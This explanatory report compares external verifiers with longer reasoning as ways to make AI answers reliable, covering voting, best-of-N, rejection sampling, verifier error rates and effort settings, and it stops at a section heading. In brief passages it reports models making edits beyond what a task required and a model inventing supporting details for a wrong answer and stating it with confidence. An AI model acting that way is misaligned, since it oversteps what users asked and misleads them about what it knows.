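# External verifiers compared with longer reasoning as ways to make AI outputs reliable

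## What are a verifier and extended reasoning, and what does reliability mean?

External verification and extended reasoning are two ways to make an AI system's answers more reliable. Most of the work on them concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In extended reasoning, one model writes more intermediate reasoning before it answers. In external verification, something else checks the answer: a second model, a program that runs tests, a proof checker, or the safeguards around a product. Both use extra computing while the system is answering (called test-time compute), so a developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose how much to use for each.

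The *generator*, which some papers call the "solver", is the model that produces the answer. A *verifier* is anything that takes a task and a proposed answer and returns a verdict or score on whether the answer is correct. When the same language model fills both roles, the checking is called *self-verification*.

### One word problem, four set-ups

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a language model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. They prompted the model in two ways. In the simplest set-up, the prompt included a similar problem with only its answer, and the model gave a single answer, 27, with no working.

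In the other, the sample problem came with its working written out. The model now wrote that 23 − 20 leaves 3, that 3 + 6 makes 9, and that the answer is 9. This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can split a sum that is too hard to do in one step into two easy ones. Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the improvement. When the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation but no content, it did about as well as with no working. The same happened when it wrote its reasoning after the answer.

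A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to produce these steps. Starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought unprompted, largely by rewarding final answers that pass an automatic check. Some products let the user set how much of this reasoning the model does. *Extended reasoning* means one model writing more text before its answer, whether it was prompted or trained to do so.

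In 2021, OpenAI described a weakness in the older chains. A model writing token by token had no mechanism for correcting itself, so a solution that went wrong rarely recovered. Reasoning models do go back and revise. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A keyword count is crude, since a model can write "wait" and then change nothing, but the gap is so wide that reasoning models probably now do a good deal of self-verification as they reason.

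A model picks its tokens partly at random, so repeated runs on the same problem take different routes. A majority vote uses this variation by returning the most common answer. If five runs on the apple problem end in 9, 29, 9, 3 and 9, the system returns 9. (The run that answered 29 forgot the lunch, and the one that answered 3 stopped before the purchase.) Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a problem usually has several correct routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. With 40 runs per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Current models hardly need a vote for a problem as simple as the apples, but the logic is the same on harder ones.

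Voting needs a program that can tell when two answers are the same. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues extracted the number after "The answer is", but a legal memo has no such number. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own text. The better of two weighting schemes barely changed the result (74.1%), because the model assigned about the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong. Its probabilities were therefore of little use for separating good solutions from bad, which is one reason to use a separate verifier.

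A vote also fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 9 and the five runs end in 3, 9, 3, 29 and 3. The vote returns 3. A verifier reads each solution alongside the problem and scores it. If the solution ending in 9 gets 0.9 and the others get less, the system returns 9, although only one run found it. Sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score is called *best-of-N*. This method fails if the verifier gives 0.95 to the solution that leaves out the lunch, because the system then returns 29 even though one of its samples was correct.

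In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an influential early verifier, a language model trained to output the probability that a solution is correct. The system returned the top-ranked of 100 solutions. OpenAI reported that a 6-billion-parameter model with such a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

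In *rejection sampling*, a closely related method, the system draws one answer, checks it, and draws another only if the verifier rejects it. This saves computation whenever an early answer passes.

### What different verifiers see and return

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts verifiers mainly by how they are built and what they output. The table simplifies this scheme and adds the checks that companies place around deployed products.

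| Kind of verifier | What it sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scoring model (*discriminative verifier*) | The task and a proposed solution, whole or step by step | A number, such as the probability that the solution is correct |
| Prompted or trained model that writes a critique (*generative verifier*) | The task, a proposed solution and, usually, instructions for judging it | A written critique, then a verdict |
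| *Rule-based check*, such as an answer matcher, a unit test or a proof checker | A final answer, a program or a formal proof, plus the reference answer, tests or rules that apply to it | Pass or fail |
| *Trust layer* | A product's output on its way to the user | A decision to pass, block, flag or escalate the output |

The term "trust layer" describes where a verifier sits in a product, and the layer can contain any of the other kinds of verifier. Rule-based checks give the same verdict every time, but they apply their rules literally. V and colleagues point out that a rule may fail to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes", even though they mean the same thing. An answer matcher also needs a reference answer, which nobody has for a new question from a customer. Unit tests and proof checkers can work without a reference answer.

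Verifiers also differ in how much of the solution they judge. An *outcome verifier* judges the whole answer or only the final result. A *process verifier* judges each step, so in the apples problem it would pass or fail 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. The difference matters when a solution reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in a right answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence. An answer matcher would accept both. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their verifier's training solutions by the final answer alone, so they marked lucky solutions like these as correct.

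### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. In a hypothetical example, a system gives one answer to each of 100 tasks and gets 60 right. The verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, 62 in all. Its *true positive rate*, the share of right answers it accepts, is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 54 out of 62, or about 87%. *Yield*, the share of tasks that end with an accepted answer, is 62%.

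Precision and yield depend on both the generator and the verifier, so they can change when the generator changes, even if the verifier's two error rates stay the same. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the exact dependence from Bayes' rule. A weak generator gives the verifier more wrong answers that it could mistakenly accept. Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the precision minus the generator's unaided accuracy. In the example, it is 27 percentage points.

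Adding the verifier raises the share of returned answers that are right from 60% to 87%, but it lowers the number of right answers returned from 60 to 54. Of the 38 users who now get no answer, 32 would have had a wrong one and six would have had a right one. A report that gives precision without yield omits the loss of those six right answers.

### Accuracy and reliability

Average accuracy is the share of test tasks that a system gets right. A system can score well on it and still be hard to depend on. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applied it to agents, meaning models that act through tools. They split it into four parts:

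- consistency, or the same behaviour on repeated runs;
- robustness, or steady performance when someone rewords the request or a tool fails;
- predictability, or confidence that tracks success;
- safety, in the narrow sense of how often the agent breaks its constraints and how much harm follows.

Their measure of consistent outcomes starts with *p*, the share of runs that succeed on a given task. The task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the system's score is the average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy. Agent A solves the same eight tasks out of ten on every run and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. Agent B solves each task on four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. Users can learn which tasks not to give agent A, but they can't do this with agent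 B, which fails equally often on every task. If a program can compare agent B's answers, a majority vote over many independent runs would bring its accuracy close to 100%. Voting would not improve agent A's accuracy, because it gets the same two tasks wrong on every run.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work that requires browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without extended reasoning, but the gain in reliability was again smaller than the gain in accuracy. The team tested only two benchmarks, each with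 a single agent design, so the size of this gap may well differ elsewhere.

Knowing when not to answer is part of predictability, and it requires both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* means that the agent reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that reports 80% on everything and succeeds on 80% of tasks has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. In the experiment, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Their discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An outside check could therefore help where the model's own confidence is poor at separating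 successes from failures.

How much reliability a user needs depends on what checks the output goes through before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but an unacceptable replacement for that person.

### Three jobs for a checker

A verifier can select among several answers, prompt a revision, or withhold an answer. Even if its error rates stay the same, it may do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a result about "verification" means little unless we know which task the verifier performed.

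Selection normally gives every task an answer, but the system can only return an answer that some run produced. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the chance that a right answer exists among the candidates, multiplied by the chance that the system picks it if it does. The candidates can often include a right answer that the system fails to pick. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated runs of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually included a right answer for 98% of problems, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the same runs stayed near 43%. When the system picks the candidate with the highest score, only the ranking matters, so a verifier that scores everything too high can still select well, though it would be useless as a gate.

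In revision, the generator receives the checker's verdict or critique and tries again. This can produce an answer that plain resampling would have missed, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the checker wrongly rejects the correct answer 9 and the generator changes it to 29, the change is a *harmful flip*, and the system would have done better without a checker.

Withholding removes answers without replacing them, so it can raise precision but lowers yield and never adds a right answer. Methods that people install for one of the other jobs sometimes end up withholding answers instead. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six reliability layers in which voting and self-correction recovered no accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. It advises production teams to track yield over raw accuracy.

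A system that uses rejection sampling may answer every task or leave some unanswered, depending on what it does when no attempt passes the check. Lu and colleagues allowed ten attempts and kept the last one if the verifier had accepted none, so every task got an answer. Iyengar's accept-or-reject system returns nothing in that case, and the task counts as a failure. However, a user who can ask a person instead may much prefer no answer to a wrong one.

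## How much more reliable are answers when a model reasons longer?

In results that developers and outside testers published in 2026, models often scored 12 to 19 points higher on hard tests at their best reasoning setting than at their lowest. Most of that gain usually comes before the highest setting. On questions that only test recall, longer reasoning helps little and can produce more wrong answers. On some easy questions with distracting details, it lowers accuracy.

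### What the extra text does

In the apple problem, writing 23 − 20 = 3 stores a number that the model needs for its next step. Longer problems need more storage. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out which person has which job, pet and house, and fills in a grid. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each deduction takes about 100 tokens. An 8 × 8 grid requires 64 deductions, or about 6,400 tokens, even if the solver never makes a wrong guess. A model that has to answer immediately has no room to write them down.

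Written steps also let a model backtrack. Suppose it guesses that the designer lives in the third house, works through the clues and ends up with two people in the same house. The guess and the contradiction are both now part of its input, so it can drop the guess and try the fourth house. It can also check a finished grid against each clue, although models vary in how well they judge their own work.

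How much a model gains from longer reasoning depends on how good it already is at the task. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, extra computing helps most when the model can reach a correct line of reasoning but often misses it. A model that is too weak for the task mostly repeats its failures, and a very strong model has few failures left to fix. The same model can therefore gain a lot on competition mathematics and nothing on simple factual questions.

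### Budgets and effort settings

*Budget forcing* is a simple way to control how long a model reasons. A reasoning model normally ends its chain of thought with a special marker and then writes its answer. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the marker when the chain reaches a limit. To lengthen it, the program suppresses the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the model s1-32B scored higher on reasoning tests as budget forcing lengthened its reasoning.

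Commercial models take either a token budget or a named effort level. These settings only loosely control how long a model reasons; Gema and colleagues found a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length. A budget that is too small can also cut the reasoning off. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) raised the budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 models from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and accuracy on one factual test rose by over six points. They attribute the gain to the models' failure to finish reasoning at the lower budget. Accuracy did not improve further when the budget was doubled to 2,048 tokens.

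Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with an effort control, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, presented as a way for business customers to manage their bills. The control has five settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max (The Decoder, *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*). For an earlier model, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* recommended the second-highest setting for difficult tasks and long unattended jobs. When a model works as an agent, a higher setting can also change what it does, for example by making it edit more files, so differences in its results across settings may reflect more than the length of its reasoning.

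### Accuracy at each setting

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives token counts and scores on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. Raising the effort setting from low to high slightly more than doubled the output and raised the score from 25% to 39%. Going from high to xhigh took about a quarter more output and added another five points. The score at max was slightly lower than at xhigh, but the difference was within the noise.

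Three other curves have a similar shape. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* scores OpenAI's September 2026 model on an index that combines several tests. All Things How reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Digital Applied (2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5 on the hardest part of FrontierCode, which tests whether an agent's code is good enough to merge into a real project.

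| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis index (points) | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5, FrontierBench (%) | 25 | – | 39 | 44.4 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 43.0 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond (%) | about 11.5 | – | – | 29.3 | 30.9 |

GPT-6 Astra gained nine of its 14 points between the low and medium reasoning settings. On the FrontierCode tasks where Fable 5 nearly tripled its score, the older GPT-5.5 scored around 5–6% at every setting, as one would expect of a model too weak for the tasks.

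The highest effort setting sometimes gives worse results. On the main FrontierCode set, Opus 5 scored best at medium effort (53.4%) and did worse above high. Anthropic found that at the top settings the model made more changes than the task required, such as tidying up nearby code, which the grader penalises. A short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss, so the model could still do the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 likewise lists high, not max, as that model's best setting on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Longer reasoning can also reach the output limit before the model finishes. When Opus 5 attempted the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of its 24 solutions hit the limit of 256,000 tokens, and Anthropic had to sample it again at lower effort.

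Headline scores don't show these differences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that its published scores are the highest the model achieved at any effort level, so a customer who runs it at low effort should expect worse performance.

An agent spreads its tokens over many steps, so testers can also vary the budget for the whole task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. They capped the reasoning in each step at 16,000 tokens and let the models submit revised answers. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath's research-level problems and TerminalBench's command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual budgets. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them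 more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget would miss some of that progress.

Longer reasoning accounts for only part of these gains. In half of the runs, the system told the model whether each submission was correct, which amounts to a perfect external verifier. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against grouping such methods under a single "budget", because lengthening one chain of reasoning, sampling many answers and searching over partial solutions fail in different ways.

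### Length or content?

A longer chain of thought gives the model more computation before it answers and usually contains more reasoning. Wei and colleagues' experiment with rows of dots suggested that extra computation alone does little. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) separated the two effects in 25 models, including many trained to reason.

Researchers sampled each model many times on the same question and paired a short solution with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. Another language model judged whether the plans matched after the numbers in both solutions were masked. Both solutions were the model's own unedited output. The difference in accuracy within these pairs estimates how much the extra length affects accuracy.

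For 13 independently trained reasoning models, longer solutions to MATH-500 competition problems were right an estimated 0.5 percentage points less often than shorter ones (uncertainty interval −1.0 to 0). However, five models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family gained 1.9 points from longer solutions. Models without reasoning training gained on grade-school problems (7.9 points for Mistral-7B) but not measurably on MATH-500.

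Wang and Reid then labelled what the extra text contained, without knowing which solutions were right. Checking a step was more common in pairs where the longer solution won than in pairs where it lost, for both the DeepSeek family and the independently trained models. Restating and elaborating were no more common in the pairs where the longer solution won.

In a second experiment, they had a language model rewrite a model's reasoning into a short version and a wordy version with the same steps. They blanked out the numbers so that the model reading the text could not copy the answer, then asked it to finish the problem. Across four models and eight tests, the wordy version typically raised accuracy by 1–4 points over the short version, although many of the individual estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they padded the short version with fluent text that contained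 no reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same.

Length alone therefore adds about nothing in most reasoning models, and explaining the same steps more fully adds a few points at best. The effort curves can still show much larger gains because Wang and Reid compared only solutions with the same plan, which excluded one of the main ways longer reasoning can help, abandoning a bad plan for a better one. The gains at higher effort probably come from changing plans and checking work. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and something reliable evaluates them.

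### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues set out to build tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer, an effect they call *inverse scaling*. They tested nine models: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek R1. In one set-up, they prompted the models to use a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they didn't specify an amount, drew five answers to each question, and compared the answers that followed shorter reasoning with those that followed longer reasoning.

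In the simplest task, models count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. When the prompt requested a specific reasoning budget, all the models were nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the prompt didn't specify a reasoning length and contained five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. With snippets of Python code as the distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's improved when the prompt requested more reasoning.

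In the longer chains, the models kept returning to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use everything in the prompt. Familiar wording also affected their answers. One question describes the birthday paradox, giving a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. Models began to solve the paradox instead of answering "one". Adding distractors to these questions tended to *raise* accuracy, especially for o3, probably because they made the questions look less like the familiar paradox.

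The other tasks are closer to ordinary work. In one, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time is the best predictor in the data, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Giving the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. On zebra puzzles, a model's longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones, and in many of them the model second-guessed sound deductions. The results were mixed when the prompt set a reasoning budget.

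Some of the evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is weaker than it looks. When a model sets its own length, its long answers often come from attempts that were already going badly, so the errors may cause the length rather than result from it. Wang and Reid found a negative correlation between length and accuracy in unmatched samples, but it disappeared when they compared solutions with the same plan. Experiments in which the prompt set the reasoning budget are better evidence of harm, and they found smaller drops in accuracy, in fewer models.

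Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. On four standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy even on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to grade-school problems.

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on 2026 models. Newer models' scores sometimes fall at the highest effort settings, but these results are a poor substitute for a replication. Opus 5's drop on FrontierBench is within the noise, and its drop on FrontierCode comes mostly from unrequested edits. Developers may have fixed the distraction problem through training, or it may remain in cases that standard tests don't cover.

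### Facts the model does not know

A model can work out an unfamiliar sum but not an obscure person's birthday. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, with no web search or other tools. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". This separates accuracy from the *hallucination ratio*, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, because an abstention counts as neither a right answer nor a wrong one.

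Most models' accuracy barely changed when they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. On FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3–5 points between low and medium effort and nothing after that.

Wrong answers often became more common as models reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the hallucination ratio rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Of the new errors from gpt-oss-20b, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Two of the 14 models gave clearly fewer wrong answers when they reasoned longer, but mostly because they abstained more. For one of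 them, Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA became "I don't know" and 7% became right answers.

The chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b suggest how this happens. Asked when a researcher received an honour, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005, and gave that wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, the answer probably did not appear after fewer tokens, but much more text followed it and often repeated it.

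Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. They consider *arbitrary facts*, such as a person's birthday, which can't be inferred from the question or from general knowledge. The model computes its reasoning from the question and its own weights, and this processing can't add information about the answer. If A is the right answer, M the trained model and Y its final output, then I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Longer reasoning therefore can't recover a birthday if the weights contain no information about it.

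Despite this limit, longer reasoning could recover a fact that is in the weights but missing from a quick answer, or combine known facts into a new conclusion. A model that detected a gap in its knowledge could also use the extra reasoning to abstain rather than guess, as Grok-3 mini did more often.

Guessing remains a problem in 2026. On AA-Omniscience, another factual test without tools, Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave 11 percentage points more right answers than Opus 4.8 but also 6 points more wrong ones, so a model can become more knowledgeable and still give more wrong answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, which defines the rate differently, reports a rise of 14 points to 50% and notes that Opus 5 answers more often than Opus 4.8 when it is uncertain. These figures compare two models rather than two effort settings, so they don't show that longer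 reasoning caused the increase.

An outside source can supply facts that are missing from a model's weights. Opus 5 scored 56.3% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Some of that gain may come from running code, which can't supply missing facts.

### Does higher accuracy bring consistent behaviour?

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Their measure of reliability includes a consistency score, which covers whether repeated runs succeed, whether the agent takes similar actions each time, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

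For robustness, they divided an agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9. The disturbances were paraphrased instructions, changed data formats and tool failures, which they injected with a probability of 20%. For predictability, they asked the agent how confident it was and squared the gap between its confidence and the outcome. At 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.81 for a failure and 0.01 for a success. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap. Overall reliability is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

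Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because the more structured tasks in τ-bench make consistent behaviour easier. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and they often failed on repeat attempts at tasks they had already solved. Most coped well with broken tools, but many had trouble with reworded requests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

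The study first appeared in February 2026. The later conference version includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. It still shows the gap between accuracy and reliability. McFadyen and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging, since newer models in their tests solved hard tasks more reliably with very large budgets.

Neither study isolates the effect of longer reasoning on consistency. Reasoning models are trained differently from other models as well as writing more, and a large agent budget also allows more tool use and repeated submissions. A cleaner test would run one model several times on each task at every effort setting, then compare the share of tasks it solves on every attempt with its average success rate.

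## How much can a verifier that makes mistakes add?

Suppose a generator attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 700 right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 630 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Precision is 630 out of 690, or 91.3%, and yield is 690 out of 1,000, or 69%.

The same verifier has much lower precision with a weak generator. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are right, it accepts 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones. Its precision is then 33.3%, so two in three accepted answers are wrong.

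### The odds formula

The pattern is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The strong generator starts with odds of 700 to 300, or 2.33. The verifier keeps 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. That leaves odds of 630 to 60, or 10.5. In general:

odds of being right after acceptance = odds before × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

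The weak generator starts with odds of 100 to 900, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.5 gives 0.5, or one right answer for every two wrong ones.

Verifier gain follows from the same quantities. If *p* is the generator's accuracy, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

gain = *pT* ÷ (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*) − *p*

The gain is 21 percentage points for the strong generator and 23 for the weak one, so a similar gain can leave one system usable and the other not. With this verifier, the gain peaks at 36 points, for a generator that is right about 32% of the time. The gain is small when the generator is nearly always right, because there is little left to improve, and when it is nearly always wrong, because the wrong answers the verifier accepts far outnumber the right ones.

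The formula also shows how good a verifier has to be to reach a given precision. A precision of 99% requires final odds of 99 to 1, so the strong generator needs a verifier with a ratio of about 42, and the weak generator needs one with a ratio of 891. If the true positive rate stays at 90%, the false positive rate has to fall from 20% to about 2% for the strong generator and to 0.1% for the weak one.

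A verifier that rejects many right answers can still be the better filter, because its effect on precision depends only on the ratio of the rates at which it accepts right and wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites two examples. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.5. A scoring model rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, a ratio of 30, although its test used artificially corrupted answers.

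### Filtering once or trying again

These figures are for filtering, where the generator gets one attempt at each task and the system returns nothing if the verifier rejects that attempt. With rejection sampling, the system tries again, so it keeps attempting the hard tasks that a filter would have dropped.

Suppose the strong generator always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others on 40% of attempts, which again averages 70%. The system resamples until the verifier accepts an answer. On the harder half, acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right from 0.67 to 3, so 75% of the final answers are right. Across all tasks, 87.5% are right, compared with 91.3% if the generator had a 70% success rate on every task.

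Filtering once gives higher precision because it drops 52% of the harder tasks but only 10% of the easier ones. Resampling answers all 1,000 tasks, averaging 1.6 attempts each. It returns 875 right answers and 125 wrong ones, compared with 630 right and 60 wrong for filtering once. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The difference is greatest when the generator is perfectly consistent. If it always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, a single filtering pass still reaches 91.3% precision. Resampling lowers precision to 70%, because the system keeps retrying the tasks it can't solve until a wrong answer gets through. Real generators can come close to this case. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of 128 MATH problems.

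Lu and colleagues treat precision as the accuracy that rejection sampling approaches with unlimited attempts. This holds for a single task, but across tasks of mixed difficulty, precision from one pass is an upper bound on that accuracy if the verifier's error rates are the same on easy and hard tasks. Verifier gain is still useful for comparing verifiers. Across all pairings of 12 generators with 12 verifiers, it predicted how much resampling helped, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

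### Why more samples stop helping

For a single task, Iyengar gives the exact chance that a system returns a right answer within *N* attempts:

success = (*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, and *a* is the chance that the attempt is right and the verifier accepts it. On the harder tasks above, *s* is 0.48 and *a* is 0.36. The success rate is 36% with one attempt, 55% with two and 72% with five, and more attempts can't raise it above *a* ÷ *s*, or 75%. With a perfect verifier, five attempts would reach 92%.

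In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this ceiling to challenge the hope that weak models could match strong ones by trying many times. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes the verifier, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct. If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing answers, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes.

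The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger test suites determined which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

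Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if computing is free but accepted errors are penalized. They scored a correct program as 1, no answer as 0, and an accepted wrong program as a negative number. The best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for an accepted error was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

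Repeated rejection is a sign of a hard task. In a simplified model with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what these figures imply for each attempt, given that the tests have rejected all the earlier ones.

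| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Chance of accepting a correct program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If accepting an incorrect program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after the first attempt.

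The coding results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, the exercises are short, and the analysis assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. Even among those models, the best number of attempts varied widely, and it was much higher for Code Llama when errors carried a small penalty. But the ceiling applies to any generator whose verifier accepts some wrong answers, and later work has mostly examined what determines how high it is.

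A verifier's error rates depend on the generator. On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a set of harder contest problems, Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when the programs come from stronger models. This is compatible with the earlier result. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably subtler, but it makes fewer of them, so its programs that pass can still be more likely to be correct. For verifiers that output a score, Iyengar attributes the rise to the acceptance threshold, which developers can adjust.

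### Stricter thresholds

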